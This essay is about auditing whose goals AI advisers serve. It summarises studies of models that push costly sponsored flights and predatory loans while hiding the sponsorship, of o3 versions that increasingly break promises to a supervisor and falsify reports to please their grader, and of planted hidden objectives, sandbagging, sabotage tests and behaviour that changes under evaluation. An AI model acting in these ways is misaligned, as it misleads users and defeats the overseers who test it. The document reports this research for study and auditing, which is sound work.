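| Whose goal | What it could favour |
|---|---|
| The user's | A laptop that suits her work and budget |
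| The developer's (the company that trained the underlying model) | A useful, lawful answer that keeps her as a customer |
| A sponsor's, or that of a shop running the chatbot | The laptop that earns it the most |
| Whatever training rewarded | The kind of answer that scored well in training |

Training can introduce a goal that nobody chose. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a grader (often a program or another model) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader scores confident answers highly, the model will learn to sound confident when it gives advice about laptops, even if the user and the developer would both prefer it to admit doubt.

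The user's goal and the seller's are easier to tell apart. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) contrasts a general assistant, which people expect to help them reach an informed decision, with a brand's own chatbot, which the brand expects to sell things. The two give much the same advice when the product suits the buyer, but their advice can differ when it doesn't or when the terms are bad. Someone using a shop's chatbot knows whose it is, but it is becoming less clear whose goals a general assistant serves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that Google put advertising into its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

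### Reading the developer's own statement

The easiest check is to read what the developer has published about how its models should behave, much as one would read a committee's remit. OpenAI first published its document, the Model Spec, in 2024, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision based partly on outside feedback. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution.

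The most useful passages in the Model Spec cover conflicts between instructions. They rank OpenAI's own rules above a user's requests, so a user can learn which take priority, but not how often the two conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the document gives more people something concrete to examine and question. But the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI intends, and a model may not behave that way.

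OpenAI has also compared the Model Spec with what the public wants. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its models, rank the same responses by the Model Spec's rules.

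On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified the wording, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the ranking of instructions.

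The public therefore had some influence, but OpenAI made the final decision. Schroeder asks more of scientists, who he thinks must accept the public's values even when they disagree. OpenAI had a fair reason for not following participants' views on some subjects. Participants judged each response on its own, and a rule that looks harmless in one conversation could allow political manipulation across millions.

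The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. An average of 80 percent could mean 90 percent agreement on three quarters of the comparisons and only 50 percent on the rest, and a user with a question about politics needs to know whether political questions are among the rest. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on people's preferences probably influenced how the ranking model applied the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of from the document. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. The survey also compared people's preferences only with the document, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT does when someone asks it for advice.

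### Changing only who profits

The most direct way to test a model for a sponsor's influence is to ask it the same question many times, changing only who profits from the answer.

Wu and colleagues did this with flights by giving 23 models the role of a booking assistant. In the system prompt (the instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user starts typing), they suggested that the assistant prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and amount of reasoning, and drew the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's bias toward particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

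Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent who seemed poor. Richer travellers may mind the extra cost less, but they would still be paying it for the company's benefit. The models didn't reliably mention the sponsorship either. In a related experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus didn't mention that a recommendation was sponsored 98 percent of the time. In another, GPT-5.1 recommended harmful sponsored services, such as predatory loans, 71 percent of the time.

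The experiment shows that an assistant that normally serves its users can stop doing so when the company running it adds a suggestion, a sentence or two long, that users never see. It doesn't show that any company makes such a suggestion. The models tested are about a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

In the flight experiment, the cheaper ticket was clearly better for the user. With most products, nobody knows the right answer, so an auditor needs a baseline. Suppose the auditor asks an assistant to recommend a laptop, 1,000 times with a note that one maker pays a commission and 1,000 times without the note. The assistant recommends that maker's laptop in 62 percent of answers with the note and 50 percent without it.

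Chance alone would produce some gap between two batches of answers. The standard error measures how far the observed gap typically strays from the true one, and here it is

√(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50/1,000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is more than five times as large, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. With fewer answers, the same gap would prove very little.

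| Answers per condition | Standard error of the gap | Gap of 12 points, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 0.5 |
| 100 | 7 points | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 5.4 |

About one in five recommendations of the sponsored laptop (120 of every 620) are made only because of the sponsor.

The auditor could improve this design by keeping the note and changing only the maker's name in it, because removing the note changes the length and wording of the instructions as well as who profits. The auditor could also ask 50 different questions 20 times each instead of one question 1,000 times. This would require the same number of answers but cover far more of what people want to know, since answers to one question reveal little about others.

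An outsider can run this test on a model that accepts custom instructions, but can't remove the commercial interests of the company behind a finished product. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) instead audits what the products recommend. It put 117 real shopping questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, to the versions that programmers use, and to Google's AI search summaries. Such an audit can show which brands appear most often, but not whether money influenced the recommendations. Because the same question can produce different recommendations when repeated, a single surprising one is poor evidence of bias.

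### Whether users notice, and what helps

Advice from a chatbot seems to steer people much more than sponsored placement in search results. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering, and towards which books. The last column below shows what share of the books a participant named were actually sponsored, on average, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

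| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels and with instructions to be subtle | 40.7% | 9.5% |

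The small fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent after the warning and labels could easily be due to chance. As in the coin-jar experiment, people who knew about a conflict of interest corrected for it too little. Those whom the chatbot persuaded were not obviously worse off, though. When they could trade the book for a dollar, they kept it about as often as the others did, and most still kept it after learning about the sponsorship. Many different books can please the same reader, so a chatbot does little harm by steering someone to one of them, but it would cost them money if it steered them to a flight at twice the price or a predatory loan.

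More specific disclosures may work better. In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds on people in Britain who were discussing public issues with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some saw a label, modelled on what European law now requires, saying that they were dealing with AI. Others learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and this did reduce persuasion. People who know only that an adviser is a machine still don't know its goal. The book buyers did know that the chatbot was promoting certain products, but opinions about public issues may be harder to shift than a choice between unfamiliar novels.

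Users can also change what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and looked for requests that would help a user avoid the sponsored flight. The best one, asking for a table of the options, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in the open-source models, and to zero in the OpenAI models. This resembles Fileva's suggestion that laypeople take the facts from experts and do the weighing themselves. A traveller who sees both prices side by side hardly needs a recommendation. A table would help less with a medical decision, where the user may not know what it should include.

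A sponsor can also influence which questions an AI adviser asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that a shopping assistant usually begins by asking what the customer needs. If it asks about battery life, on which the sponsor's laptop does well, and never about weight, the customer may answer truthfully and still end up with a laptop that is too heavy for her. The recommendation would still follow from her answers. A test that starts with a complete description of her needs would miss this. An auditor should instead run the whole conversation with a simulated customer whose priorities stay fixed, and compare the recommendation with the one that best fits those priorities. The paper demonstrates the problem only with simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show how often real assistants do this.

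### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

A test that varies the sponsor can't reveal a goal that comes from training, because the grader influences every answer. Such a goal is also usually invisible, because a model that pursues high scores and a model that serves users will give identical answers whenever the grader rewards what users want. This is the AI version of Duijf's point that a record of good advice can't distinguish skill from shared goals.

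Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, separate the two possibilities by changing what a model has learned about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it "believes" the grader rewards, where a belief is information the model has absorbed that changes what it does.

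Their method has three steps:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, describing a world in which the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. For example, the grader might reward single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
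3. Give both copies the same tasks, and see whose preference each one follows.

If the first copy uses single quotation marks much more often than the second, its behaviour follows the grader's preference. The researchers chose matters of style because neither option is more correct than the other, so the model has no other reason to switch. They used training documents to teach the model the grader's preference because a model may disbelieve a direct statement or recognise it as a test.

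The documents have to describe the grader and another party as wanting opposite things. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference at a time, and models often inferred that others shared it. A model that starts using single quotation marks after learning that the grader likes them may be doing so because it assumes users like them too. That explanation no longer works when the documents describe users as wanting the opposite.

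The researchers tested whether the method could identify the targets of three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly could, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think that model had learned its role poorly, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. But that also means the check was weakest for pleasing users, the goal users care about most.

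They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped the two goals.

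| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. When the documents favoured finishing, the odds of the early version breaking its promise were about twice as high, and the odds for the late version were about 68 times as high. For the coding styles, the researchers use the logarithm of this ratio, because a style that a model already uses 98 percent of the time can rise by only two percentage points. The late version showed a similarly large gap in a second test, about falsifying reports. When the documents matched what a developer would want, it looked almost perfectly honest, and someone who saw only that condition would have had no reason to worry.

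None of these versions of o3 is the product that people used, and promises about coding tools differ from advice about chemotherapy or laptops. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that reward-seeking can depend on the setting. A model might follow its grader closely in programming, where training is intensive, and much less in conversation. The study therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT gives advice in order to score well. But developers could test advice with the same method. They could train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards agreement but users want frank criticism, train another on the reverse, and ask both to assess the same business plan.

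Patients and shoppers can't run such an experiment, because it requires retraining the model. Outside researchers can if the developer releases the trained model itself, and Højmark and colleagues did so with two models. They compared the ordinary version of each with one trained to cheat on its tests. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average gap in favour of the grader on one coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The method therefore detected the expected difference in both models, though its size varied a lot between them.

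### Looking for a planted goal

The previous tests start with a suspicion about who benefits. Auditors can also search a model for hidden goals without suspecting a particular one. One way to test how well they do this is to hide a goal in a model and see whether they find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents describing odd preferences that graders supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these preferences, and it came to exploit others too. Someone who asked it for a recipe might get unwanted chocolate, because the model wrote the recipe to suit graders rather than the user.

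Four teams who didn't know about the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but ordinary users can also only talk to the model, and they have less time and training. Somebody had designed the planted goal and could describe it in a sentence, whereas a goal that arises by accident might be vaguer and harder to recognise.

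The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run a similar game with models that deliberately perform worse than they can. In December 2025 AISI published the results for ten detection methods, and the auditors couldn't reliably identify those models.

AISI also tests models without planting anything in them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. AISI tested four models and examined whether each could tell an evaluation from real use. In tests of two later Claude models, AISI found that neither attempted sabotage unprompted, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of being evaluated.

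### When a model recognises the test

That caveat applies to every test in this section. An AI adviser that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested, so a good result doesn't show how it will advise the public.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. The article covered AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which finds that several properties that let people track what models are doing have weakened. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. Reading a model's written reasoning is therefore becoming a less dependable way to check why it recommended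 something.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tries to measure whether it acts on it by examining the model's internal workings during simulated conversations and scoring how far awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of conversations with Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. It criticizes Anthropic for not revealing how the choices changed. The safety results are too good if awareness made the model more careful, but they may be too bad if it made the model play along with an obviously artificial scenario. Anthropic asks its models, in its constitution, to behave consistently whether or not they think someone is testing them, so readers have some claim to know how far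 they do.

Two small pieces of evidence suggest that the effect can go either way. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, where cheating went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

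*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. A model that wrongly guesses what the tester is looking for may therefore fail a test of something it does well in practice.

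Finding a gap between conditions is usually more informative than finding none. If an assistant favours the sponsor's laptop even in a test it could have recognised, it probably does so elsewhere too, unless it took the note about commission to mean that the tester wanted the sponsored answer. If the assistant shows no favouritism, it may be impartial or may have recognised the test. Auditors can help rule out recognition by using questions that real people have asked, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* does, and by comparing the test results with anonymised records of ordinary use, which usually only the company has.

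### What carries over from human advisers

AI advisers are easier to test repeatedly than human ones. Few patients get the hundred or so pieces of advice they would need to estimate how well a doctor's goals match theirs, but an auditor can collect a hundred answers from a chatbot in minutes. The auditor can also present exactly the same patient twice, once with a fee attached to the treatment and once without, which is impossible with a doctor. Johnson and Rehavi could only approximate that comparison for obstetricians.

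The usual signs that a person is trustworthy are less useful for judging an AI adviser. A model's high score on a medical exam, like a doctor's credentials, shows nothing about its goals. Unlike a doctor, a model doesn't risk a career by giving self-serving advice. Its developer can be sued or lose its reputation, but that is a deterrent only if someone notices a pattern across many users, and few of Salvi's book buyers noticed anything.

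The question "What would you do?" also loses its point when the adviser is an AI. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* takes its title from an answer in which an AI assistant presents a phone as the one it would choose for itself. An assistant will never pay for a phone or carry one, so saying this adds no evidence for the recommendation. The assistant also can't share the user's circumstances, as a doctor with young children might share a patient's. It has to learn them from what she types, so a question like Ana's is more useful if it spells out the career and the months of treatment. She can then change one of those details and ask again. If the advice stays the same when she says she is seventy-five and retired, it probably never depended on her priorities.

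Evidence about an AI adviser also goes out of date quickly. A family doctor's habits may stay much the same for decades, but Fable 5.2 reacted to a sentence that barely affected its predecessor, so auditors have to repeat their tests with each new version. A second opinion is also worth less if it comes from the same source. Two conversations with the same chatbot are almost certain to share a blind spot, as two doctors who trained together may. A user who wants an independent view would do better to ask a person or a system from a different company, preferably one that earns nothing from the sale.
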